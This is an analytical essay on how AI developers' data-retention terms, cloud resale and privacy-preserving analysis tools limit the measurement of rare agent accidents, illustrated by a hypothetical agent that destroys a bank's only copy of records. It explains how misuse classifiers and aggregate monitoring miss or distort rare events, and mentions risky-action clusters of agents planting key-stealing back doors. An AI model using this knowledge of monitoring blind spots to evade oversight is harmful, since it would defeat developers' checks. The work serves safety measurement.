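Even with ZDR, Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session as a possible violation of its usage policy. Its general commercial policy lets it keep the classifier's scores for flagged chats for up to seven years. Anthropic may also keep data where the law requires it. OpenAI, even under ZDR, keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

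Flagged sessions are a bad sample for studying accidents because a misuse classifier isn't designed to flag sessions like the bank engineer's. The sessions retained from ZDR customers would include attempted attacks, legitimate security tests that resemble attacks, and sessions flagged by mistake. A researcher who treated them as typical would misjudge how banks use agents.

Anthropic also keeps the results of its user-safety classifiers for ZDR customers. This shows that a developer can count some kinds of event without storing the text in which they occurred. A classifier processes the session as it happens, and the developer keeps only the result. In principle the same method could count accidental deletions, but Anthropic says it keeps these results to enforce its usage policy, which an accident doesn't violate. To count them, the company would need a different classifier and probably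 its customers' agreement to the new purpose.

Some features can't work without storage. ZDR can cover the exchange when an agent proposes a shell command through Anthropic's API and the customer's machine runs it, as happened at the bank. If the agent instead runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, the company may keep data from the container for up to 30 days. It keeps batches of requests for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent's sessions, stores transcripts until the customer deletes them and isn't eligible for ZDR unless the customer hosts the agent itself. OpenAI's `/v1/agents` service is also ineligible for ZDR and saves its application state until the customer deletes it.

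A customer can therefore have ZDR and still leave complete transcripts with a developer. Anthropic warns API customers not to rely on the API to block features that ZDR doesn't cover, so a programmer who adds hosted code execution to an internal tool may unknowingly let Anthropic retain data. For Claude Code on its Enterprise plan, however, Anthropic disables features that would have to store prompts or responses.

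The last exception is for usage statistics. If an account's owner turns on metrics logging in Claude Code so that administrators can see how staff use it, Anthropic says that ZDR doesn't apply to the logged metrics. These metrics can help measure how much a firm uses the agent, which could serve as the denominator of a rate, but they can't help count deletions.

### One employee, two contracts

Anthropic grants ZDR to an organisation, meaning one customer account with its own settings, and it covers only requests made under that account. If the same bank later opens a second organisation, the arrangement doesn't extend to it. Nor does the arrangement cover an engineer's requests when she signs in to Claude Code with her personal account or an API key from another organisation, even if she is working on the bank's code.

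Her personal settings then apply. If she has allowed training on a Pro plan, Anthropic may keep that session, in de-identified form, for up to five years. The bank's insistence on zero retention would then have led Anthropic to keep its code for longer than on the standard API, and under a consumer account. Anthropic offers settings that force staff to log in to the approved organisation, but the bank's administrators have to install them. The work on personal accounts that Rao and colleagues' workshop participants complained about can therefore stay in the consumer data for years. Some of the people who do this work have bypassed their employer's rules, and they may supervise agents differently from their colleagues.

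Retention can vary inside a firm even when everyone uses the right account. OpenAI lets an approved customer choose ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or neither for each project. Anthropic lets a ZDR organisation turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, a separately managed part of the account. A bank might allow retention for its public website and refuse it for its payment systems. The developer would then have data from the bank, but not from the agents that could do the most damage there.

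### When the cloud provider is the data processor

A data processor handles data for a customer, under the customer's instructions. Anthropic is the processor when it runs the service that receives the prompts, including a version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages. On Amazon Bedrock and in the version that Google manages, the cloud provider is the processor, and Anthropic refers customers to that provider's retention terms. Anthropic's 30-day retention default for commercial customers doesn't apply to an engineer who uses Claude through Bedrock.

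AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists what Amazon's cloud business stores to detect abuse. For OpenAI models other than the open-weight ones, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full ZDR. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which are Covered Models, it generally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review what the classifier flags. AWS says it doesn't share the retained inputs and outputs with the model developers.

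Less data is kept when customers use older Claude models. AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data AWS doesn't retain, whatever mode the customer has set. If the bank's engineer had used that model through Bedrock, neither Anthropic nor AWS would normally have kept the deletion command, so only the bank's own records could show what had happened.

The model's maker may still receive some figures. An earlier version of AWS's page on abuse detection said that AWS might compile metrics from its classifiers and share them with model providers, but the current page doesn't mention sharing them. An older copy of the terms for Claude on Bedrock says that Anthropic receives usage data from AWS, including notifications about volume, but no customer content. Under those terms, Anthropic could have known roughly how much Bedrock customers used Claude, but could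 not have examined Claude's actions.

These arrangements can change within months. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers to select a mode called `provider_data_share`, which let AWS share their inputs and outputs with Anthropic, the model's maker. AWS now calls that mode a legacy setting and says it doesn't share content with model providers. An analyst relying on the launch instructions would wrongly conclude that Anthropic can read current Fable sessions on Bedrock.

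Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers detect suspicious activity. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, and others can apply for an exception. If large firms are the most likely to sign such agreements, the exemption alone will leave them underrepresented in Google's abuse logs. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for partner models, which are made by other companies.

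Google and Anthropic describe the treatment of Covered Models differently. Google says customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must enable sharing of their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic says data retained on Google's platform stays in Google's environment. The public pages don't resolve this difference, so anyone making a claim about who can inspect those sessions would need to see the customer's agreement.

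### Why a bank can't simply agree to retention

A company's own lawyers may have the strongest objection to letting a developer keep or read the company's data. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients from disclosure in court, and an opponent may argue that a client lost that protection by sharing them with an outside company. An agent that searches a bank's files could put a privileged document in its prompt without anyone intending it. If the developer keeps the prompt, it holds another copy that someone might demand in a lawsuit.

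Banks also hold information that can move markets, such as merger plans, and restrict which of their own employees may see it. Their obligations still apply when they pass the information to a supplier. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's head of information security says the bank wants to keep custody of its logs because of its obligations to customers, employees and regulators.

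Other firms, such as consultancies and software contractors, may have signed confidentiality agreements with dozens of clients, and could have to go back to each one before letting a new supplier retain data. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* wanted retained data held in its own environment, and mentioned its clients' work as well as its own. Another contributor says eight members of an industry group worked with Anthropic on what a systemically important bank would need. They had to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data.

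HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, doesn't require hospitals to have their agents' sessions deleted immediately, although health records are often given as a reason for doing so. It allows a hospital to share patient records with a supplier under a contract called a business associate agreement. Anthropic offers HIPAA-ready API access as an alternative to ZDR and says it can retain data under this arrangement, with encryption, access controls and audit logs, though a hospital may still prefer ZDR. The API arrangement doesn't cover Claude Code, but Enterprise customers can configure the local program so that their agreement covers it.

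Article 28 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a processor to act on the customer's documented instructions. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, links Anthropic's data-processing agreement to that article. Anthropic says it processes commercial customers' data only as they instruct, to provide the service. If a processor decides by itself to use personal data for a new purpose, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, with a controller's legal duties. A study of agent accidents could be such a purpose. The customer could instruct Anthropic to carry out the study, or Anthropic could use truly anonymous data, but session transcripts are hard to anonymise because names and email addresses appear in code, file paths and error messages.

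These grounds restrict who may hold the data and for what purpose, and they make permission hard to obtain, but none of them is a general ban on storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the more than 100 enterprise customers it spoke with found models with data retention "difficult to use". Anthropic and its customers made these statements to promote a new product, so they may exaggerate the obstacles a little. Even so, a bank seems to have little reason to spend months of its lawyers' time so that a supplier can estimate an error rate.

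### The preservation order in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

In 2025 a court overrode some of these terms. The New York Times and other plaintiffs were suing OpenAI over the use of their work to train its models, and Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang of the federal court for the Southern District of New York ordered the company to preserve data (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025). Her order of 13 May covered all output logs, including temporary chats, API responses and data that users had asked OpenAI to delete (LexBlog, *Too Big to Preserve*, 2025).

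According to OpenAI, the court clarified on 27 May that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI said the order also exempted ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities) and API customers using ZDR, but applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to API customers without ZDR. OpenAI was a party to the dispute and wanted to reassure its business customers, but it had little reason to misstate which accounts were exempt.

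So retention did differ by type of account, but some businesses were treated the same as consumers. A small firm on the Team plan was in the same position as a hobbyist, and so was a company that had built an agent on the ordinary API. ZDR customers were exempt because OpenAI hadn't stored their prompts and outputs and so had nothing to preserve. OpenAI did store Enterprise conversations, for as long as each customer's administrators chose, but the court exempted them anyway. It is therefore more accurate to say that the order affected customers on standard terms than that it affected consumers and hobbyists.

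A later demand in the same case did single out consumers. The Times sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample. OpenAI said the demand didn't affect Enterprise, Edu, Business or API customers, so even a sample that represented consumer chats well could contain nothing about a bank's agents.

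OpenAI's duty to keep new data under the order ended on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. The company still stores a limited set of data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. For those months OpenAI held content it would otherwise have deleted, including API traffic from businesses. A study of rare agent failures needs this kind of archive, but only a small, audited legal and security team could open it, and OpenAI said the team could use it only to meet legal obligations.

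## Reconstruct agent actions from the records that remain

A developer that has received a session, still holds it and may lawfully analyse it can try to work out what the agent did. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy is a useful test of how much a developer can reconstruct, because the company used its two main kinds of record: 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from its public API, and whole sessions from Claude Code.

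### What one sampled tool call can tell

Each call in the API sample came with the customer's standing instructions to the model and the conversation up to that point. Claude read all of this and estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved. If the bank had built an agent on the API and it had proposed deleting `~/`, Claude could have compared the command with the engineer's request. It would not have had the next call, in which the agent might have noticed the loss.

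Anthropic can't reliably group API requests into sessions, because only the customer's software keeps track of which requests belong together. A customer may run hundreds of agents at once, cut old messages to save tokens, or start subagents with fresh instructions. Two requests that arrive a second apart may be part of the same job or of unrelated ones.

This makes it hard to turn a share of calls into a share of sessions. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released a record of their own work with Claude Code and Codex that contains about 430,000 tool calls in roughly 4,300 sessions, or about 100 calls a session. If API sessions were equally long, Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible would mean an average of 0.8 irreversible calls per session. The API sample would then be consistent with any share of sessions containing an irreversible action from 0.8%, if those calls all came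 from sessions that did nothing else, to 80%, if no session had more than one.

Anthropic used whole Claude Code sessions to measure how long the agent worked before stopping, what users approved in advance and when they interrupted. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, so a fault that appears only in a hospital's agent is unlikely to turn up in these sessions, however well Anthropic links them. The API sample is more varied, and its groups of similar actions include retrieving patients' medical records and moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory.

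### The 80%, 73% and 0.8% figures

Anthropic reported that 80% of the sampled tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Another 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but some of its "human involved" labels were wrong. Claude could make this mistake with an agent that moderates forum posts, which reads human messages without anyone steering it. If one in ten of the "human involved" labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem with Claude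 Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. According to its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), when a user has Claude Code start new agent sessions, the model writes "user" messages that can look just like ones a person typed.

Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound. In a footnote, it also calls 80% an upper bound on direct human oversight, but that figure includes safeguards that need no person, such as restricted permissions, so it does not measure the share of actions that people supervise. The bound accounts only for the classifier's known mistakes. A customer's staff may review an agent's work after it leaves the API, and Anthropic would have no record of that review, so some calls that looked unsupervised may have been supervised.

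The average also combines simple and complex tasks. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic could not separate evaluations from real use. In its published examples, the group of actions with the highest average risk, 6.0 on a scale of 1 to 10, was building back doors that steal API keys and disguising them as ordinary features. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups are security evaluations. A good evaluation gives the agent a made-up company with believable files, so the text that reaches the server looks like text from a real company. If a sample contains 100 apparent thefts and 95 are tests, an analyst who counts them all would report a rate 20 times too high. Discarding everything that looks like a test could remove real thefts,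 since an attacker can easily tell the model that it is taking part in a test.

Sampling by tool call also gives long sessions more weight. A coding session with 100 calls is 50 times as likely to supply any given sampled call as a customer-service conversation with two. Anthropic warns that this overrepresents work such as software engineering, where agents edit files repeatedly, so software accounts for nearly half of the calls but not necessarily half of the deployments. Sampling by call can also make harm look rarer than it is to the people affected. An agent that reads 99 files and then emails the wrong customer takes an irreversible action in only 1% of its calls, even though every such session includes one.

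None of these distortions favours consumers in particular, because the sample consists of traffic from API customers and gives more weight to those that run the longest jobs.

### Whole sessions and the people behind them

Linked sessions allow better measurements, but the results can still be hard to interpret. In Claude Code, the median turn (the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic focused more on the longest 0.1% of turns. The cutoff for this group rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

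Anthropic pointed to the end of holiday hobby projects and to a doubling of users between January and mid-February. It thought the most likely explanation was a combination of these and other causes. If the rate of accidental deletions had fallen in the same weeks, it would have been just as hard to tell whether the agent had become safer. Following the same accounts from December into February would remove the effect of new users, but not the effect of existing users going from hobby projects back to office work.

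Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used records of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026 to study how well the work went. A classifier read each transcript and judged whether the user had succeeded. Other classifiers rated the evidence of success, such as passing tests or saved changes in git, and of trouble, such as errors or complaints. The strictest measure, "verified success", required both a favourable judgment and at least one piece of hard evidence of success.

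Anthropic compared some of these labels with telemetry that the program records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the telemetry. This is a good check because the telemetry doesn't depend on a model's reading of the session. The same check would be hard to apply to the bank engineer's deletion, since no automatic count separates the files she wanted deleted from those she wanted to keep. Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a stronger model, which agreed with them on the majority of sessions. The company notes that some sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

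Anthropic's study excludes sessions run through other companies' code editors, through software development kits (which let programmers build Claude Code into their own tools) and in "headless" mode, where the user gives a single prompt and there is no further conversation. Anthropic calls this use a substantial share of activity. It matters a great deal for safety because much of it is automated, and an agent in an overnight build pipeline may have nobody available to interrupt it. A rate of unsafe actions from the interactive sessions could not safely be applied to such an agent.

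The study's main text and footnotes list the interfaces it covered (the terminal, Claude.ai and the desktop app), but not the subscription plans. Anthropic used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for nearly all of the classifiers, which suggests that it labelled the seven months of sessions together. By April, its 30-day retention limit would normally have removed October's sessions from Team and Enterprise accounts, and from consumers who decline training. The early part of the sample would then have come largely from consumers who allow training. Retention limits could therefore have skewed the sample toward consumers, although Anthropic may instead have set sessions aside as they arrived.

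### Ten ordinary tool calls

Suppose the bank asks an agent to free space on the server that builds the bank's software. The main agent makes seven tool calls, then starts a subagent and tells it to check the disk and clear any temporary files.

| Call | Agent | Action | How it looks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main | List the largest folders | Harmless |
| 2 | Main | Read the notes on one of them, `ledger-2019` | Harmless |
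| 3 | Main | Search the code for uses of that folder, and find none | Careful |
| 4 | Main | Copy the folder to `/tmp/hold` | Careful |
| 5 | Main | Confirm that the copy matches | Careful |
| 6 | Main | Delete the original | Reversible, because a copy exists |
| 7 | Main | Run the tests, which pass | Careful |
| 8 | Subagent | Measure the free space | Harmless |
| 9 | Subagent | List the contents of `/tmp` | Harmless |
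| 10 | Subagent | Delete the contents of `/tmp` | Routine |

The folder held the bank's only copy of records it still needed, and call 10 destroyed them. In Anthropic's data, one user prompt set off about ten actions on average, so this was not a long chain.

Suppose the bank had built this agent on the API, and Anthropic sampled one call in every 1,000. The sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten calls (1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.01) and a one-in-a-million chance of including both deletions. Even if it included both, Anthropic could not reliably connect them. The subagent's request contains its own short instructions but not the main agent's history, so call 10 would look to a classifier like an agent clearing temporary files as instructed. If the main agent had made all ten calls itself, the context of the last call would normally have included the copy and the deletion, and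 the classifier would have had a fair chance of detecting the problem.

The next table shows what each record would likely yield. The middle two rows assume the same work took place in Claude Code.

| Record | What it contains | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of API calls | Usually none of the ten calls | Nothing, or one low-risk action |
| Whole Claude Code session | All ten calls in order | Data loss, if a classifier looks for the deletion of a last copy |
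| Success labels from the expertise study | A judgment of the session and the evidence for it | Success, and perhaps "verified" success because the tests passed |
| The bank's disk and backups | What survived | A missing folder, once somebody looks for it |

The third row would mislead a reader most, because it would describe the accident as good work. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot measure what happens in the world after a session. An analyst who has the whole session can therefore reconstruct this accident only if they ask the right question about it.

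### How Clio turns sessions into totals

Anthropic's staff use a system now called Anthropic Insights, originally called Clio, instead of reading the sessions behind these studies. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a process that works roughly as follows.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
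2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar meanings have similar values. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
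6. Staff see the titles, the summaries and the totals.

If the question has fixed answers, such as yes or no, the system counts the answers and doesn't need to cluster them.

Clio is good at identifying what large numbers of people do. In a test by Tamkin and colleagues on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, it assigned chats to the right broad category with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam designed to fool search engines. That kind of abuse can be invisible in any one conversation, but it stands out in Clio because many accounts are doing the same thing.

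An accident at one bank may be obvious in the session where it happened but not recur in any other account. Tamkin and colleagues also treat as private anything that could identify a small business, so the system is meant to suppress details that point to one small customer.

### What the minimums remove

Anthropic hasn't published the minimums it used in the autonomy study, but it says they applied to both tool calls and customers, and that tasks performed by only a few customers would not appear. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper on attacks against Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum. At the assumed rate of one accidental deletion in 100,000 sessions, the expertise study would contain about four, and a minimum of 50 would remove them. Anthropic would need about five million sessions to reach 50, and those 50 deletions would still have to come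 from enough different accounts. If the fault occurred only in one bank's unusual setup, no amount of extra data would meet the minimum for accounts.

Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small on their own instead of dropping them, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The four accidents might then end up in a large cluster about managing files, where the average risk score would hide them. If 999 actions in such a cluster score 2 and one scores 9, the mean is 2.007.

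Questions with fixed answers partly get around this. In the appendix's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. Even if the system suppresses the last category, a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Similarly, an analyst who knew that 399,996 of 400,000 sessions had the answer "no data lost" could infer that the other four did not. This would give her a rate but not tell her what had gone wrong, and the rate would be correct only if the labels were.

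### Labels that nobody can check by reading

For rare events, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches all four accidental deletions among the 400,000 sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 4,000 ordinary sessions along with the four accidents. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would still flag about 400 ordinary sessions, and counting the flagged sessions would give an estimate of accidents about 100 times too high.

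The staff who run these studies can't sort out the flagged sessions by reading them, so they have to find mistakes in other ways. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic opened its tool to research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR. *Enabling independent research* explains that Anthropic's own teams reword their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do so on Claude data because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

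Anthropic warned the groups that its system's mistakes also tend to make conversations look worse than they were. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. The prompt for the cluster summaries also encourages Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so a mild disagreement can end up under an alarming title. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed categories instead. Its published accuracy figures apply to the topics of conversations, and the original validation did not cover judgments about the model's behaviour.

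So privacy-preserving analysis can miss rare accidents because of the minimums and overstate minor ones because of the labels. These errors won't cancel out exactly, and an analyst who can't read any sessions has little idea which is larger.

Developers can test a classifier on sessions that people are allowed to read. Anthropic checked the labels in its autonomy study against internal data where possible. It could also write synthetic sessions that include accidents, or use the transcripts that some users agree to share after a survey. But a classifier for a one-in-100,000 event needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. If it raises no false alarms on n accident-free sessions, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 accident-free sessions with no false alarms.

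Reading only the flagged sessions would be much easier. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, reviewers would need access to about 4,000 of the 400,000 sessions. Developers' reviewers can already open certain conversations that an automated system flags for misuse. A bank might more readily agree to let somebody read 1% of its sessions, under controls, than all of them.

### Differential privacy

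Privacy researchers are pushing for stronger protection, some forms of which would make rare accidents even harder to find. Annamalai and colleagues tested an attack on a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats. An attacker who planted conversations in the data could get Clio's summaries to reveal a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was sampling. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, though it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster substantially. That is sensible for privacy, but an accident would then have to affect more people before it appeared in the results.

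Annamalai and colleagues argue for formal guarantees instead, and the best-known is differential privacy. A procedure M has this property, with a privacy setting ε, if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr means probability, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7. If a summary had a 1% chance of mentioning deleted home directories without the bank engineer's session, including that session could raise the chance to at most about 2.7%. By design, then, a method with this guarantee can't reliably report an accident that happened to one person.

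Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to Clio because its output is free text. *Urania* (2025) presents what it calls the first differentially private system for summarising conversations with chatbots. Researchers have since used it on material they could not view. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) analyses how people use Nano Banana, Google's image generator, from summaries of clustered prompts. The privacy guarantee covers both the clustering and the follow-up questions, so it doesn't depend on a model removing names. The method loses rare cases, but this matters little when studying viral trends, which involve many people.

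Differential privacy is more promising for counting. A common method adds random noise to a total. With ε = 1, the noise in a simple count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so four accidents might appear as three or six. That is accurate enough for a rough rate and doesn't require a minimum of 50. The noise has to be much larger if the guarantee must hide everything about a customer. The bank, for example, might contribute up to 1,000 sessions, any of which could include an accident. Protecting all of them would raise the standard deviation to about 1,400, which is too high to detect four accidents.

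## Find out which users the published data leave out

A sample of 400,000 sessions is weak evidence about banks if no bank's session could have entered it. Developers usually disclose which users they left out, but rarely in the sentence that people quote. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes its data as "a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations". The sample represents only logged-in adults on consumer plans who let OpenAI train on their messages, and it excludes conversations they had deleted.

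### How to audit a dataset's population

Four checks will find most gaps of this kind.

1. List every type of account that could have produced the activity. For an agent, that means consumer plans, team and enterprise plans, the developer's own API, the same model bought through another company's cloud, and any copy that runs on users' hardware.
2. Find the exclusions. Many are in the methods section, but authors also put them in footnotes, figure captions and appendices.
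3. Look for consent filters in each analysis separately. A paper may use all accounts for one chart and only consenting consumers for the next.
4. Ask what share of all activity could have entered the dataset, and whether the authors measure that share in users, sessions or tokens.

The ChatGPT study covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not Business, Enterprise or Education. Within those consumer plans, Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of training, gave their age as under 18 or were logged out, as well as deleted conversations and deactivated or banned accounts. Excluding banned accounts and deleted conversations is reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but in a safety study it could remove the worst misuse and the conversations that users most regretted.

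About 1.1 million conversations remained, and the researchers classified one message from each. The sample is tiny compared with the about 2.6 billion messages consumers were sending each day by June 2025, but that isn't a problem in itself for a random sample.

The consent filter affects one of the study's best-known figures. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 73% of consumer messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. They measured that share among users who allow training, then applied it to a total covering all consumer-plan users. If people who do confidential work in ChatGPT are more likely to opt out, the true share of work messages is higher than the reported 27%.

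The answer to the last check can depend on whether one counts users or tokens. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use conducted for OpenAI, found that fewer than 1% of active users on individual plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens that people on those plans received from Codex and ChatGPT together. A dataset of only ChatGPT conversations would therefore include nearly all the users but miss about a sixth of the output. It would also miss most of the work in which a model edits files and runs commands.

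Suppose that 30% of an agent's tool calls come from consumers who allow training, 10% from consumers who decline, 35% from businesses on standard terms, 10% from zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers and 15% from customers who buy the model through another company's cloud. A study of consenting consumers would cover 30% of the calls, while a study of everything the developer ordinarily stores would cover 75%. These percentages are invented, and only the companies that serve the model could supply real ones.

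### What the main usage studies include

Johnston and colleagues compare three groups: individual users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, organisational users on Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. Someone who runs Codex with an API key fits none of these definitions unless they work at OpenAI.

The Economic Index is Anthropic's regular study of how people use Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the March 2026 edition drew on one million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API. Anthropic (2026) reports that all of them came from a single week, 5 to 12 February. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling conversations every day.

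In the table, "out" means that the study's rules exclude the group. Every consumer-only study excludes ZDR customers because developers offer ZDR to organisations.

| Study | Sample and dates | Business accounts | ZDR customers | Users who decline training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT | About 1.1 million conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | Out | Out | Out |
| Johnston and colleagues, who uses Codex and for what | Samples of 3% or 4% of users for several charts, up to 11 June 2026 | Business and Enterprise plans in | Not stated | No exclusion stated |
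| Johnston and colleagues, length of Codex tasks | 0.1% of individual accounts that allow training, November 2025 to May 2026 | Out | Out | Out |
| Anthropic, Economic Index, June 2026 | Daily samples, including April and May 2026 | Direct API customers in | Not broken out | Not broken out |
| Anthropic, expertise in Claude Code | About 400,000 sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 | Plans not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
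| Anthropic's pilot, METR's study of Claude Code | About 250,000 conversations, April to May 2026 | Out | Out | Out |
| Anthropic's pilot, Stanford and Oxford studies of Claude.ai | About 250,000 conversations each, April to May 2026 | Out | Out | No exclusion stated |

The Economic Index's change to daily sampling could reduce one source of bias, the difference in how long users' data are kept. If Anthropic classifies a session within days of receiving it, the difference between 30 days' retention for a business and five years for a consenting consumer hardly matters. It still matters in a study that goes back through seven months of stored sessions.

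The index's API data include only traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic, so they omit a bank that uses Amazon Bedrock. The API sample in the autonomy study omits it too.

Both companies also leave unattended work out of some of their main measurements. Johnston and colleagues drop turns that aren't interactive, such as those in a batch script, when they measure how long Codex runs each day. Anthropic dropped similar runs from its expertise study. It says it can't see the excluded sessions from end to end, as it can on its own interfaces, even when a person is present. An agent that a bank runs overnight could therefore be missing from both companies' figures on interactive use, whatever the bank's contract permits.

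Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers has the narrowest population of all. Anthropic supplied no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, and for Claude Code it supplied only data from consumers who allow training. It later cited this exclusion as a reason to think the published results couldn't expose a company's private tools. The exclusion also keeps outside researchers from studying how businesses use agents, so they can check Anthropic's findings about consumers but not its findings about business customers.

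After sampling, Anthropic's staff also redacted or removed 1.8% of the clusters in METR's results, which accounted for about 3% of the conversations. In the pilot as a whole, they shared most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users had got around safeguards. An auditor interested in attacks on agents would need to know about this step.

### Public collections of transcripts

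Outside researchers can avoid developers' privacy rules by collecting transcripts that people agree to publish. The great advantage of these collections is that anyone can read the sessions, but the people who publish them are an unusual group.

SWE-chat, a 2026 dataset by Baumann and colleagues, contains real sessions from open-source developers who used coding agents. According to Johnston and colleagues, it shows that use varied widely, users often had to correct the agent, and the sessions often differed from the tidy tasks in benchmarks. Open-source developers can publish their sessions because the code is already public, but a bank's engineer can't publish hers, which involve internal systems that rarely appear in open projects.

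Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released a detailed record of their own work, but it covers only one group of researchers. WildChat leans toward casual use, which undermined some of the questions in Anthropic's pilot. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), public datasets in general have this problem and may not reflect how most people use AI, though Anthropic has an interest in the value of its own data.

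Even studies of private data may use public transcripts as examples. Anthropic illustrated its classifiers for expertise and success with paraphrased sessions, many of them from SWE-chat. Readers judging whether the labels "expert" and "verified success" are sensible therefore see mostly examples from open projects. The classifiers may work equally well on a bank's sessions, but readers can't confirm that from these examples.

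People who use consumer agents for tasks other than coding are another group. Johnston and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues of Perplexity's browser agent, which people used for productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel, in personal, professional and educational settings. An agent that books the wrong flight needs different safety measures from one that deletes a folder, so a rate measured for browser agents couldn't replace one measured for terminal agents, even if the same people used both.

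### Data for training and for realistic tests

Usage studies can include businesses without anyone reading their sessions. Training on those sessions is more restricted, because businesses have to opt in and not all of them can. Anthropic's Development Partner Program is open only to customers of its own API, so a firm that uses Claude through Bedrock or Google's platform can't share that traffic through the program.

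OpenAI has had a similar restriction. Its terms, as quoted in The Prompt Factory's *Do AI Coding Agents train on your data?*, let owners of API accounts opt in to sharing their data through a setting, but didn't offer that setting to certain organisations, including Enterprise customers and those with zero data retention (ZDR).

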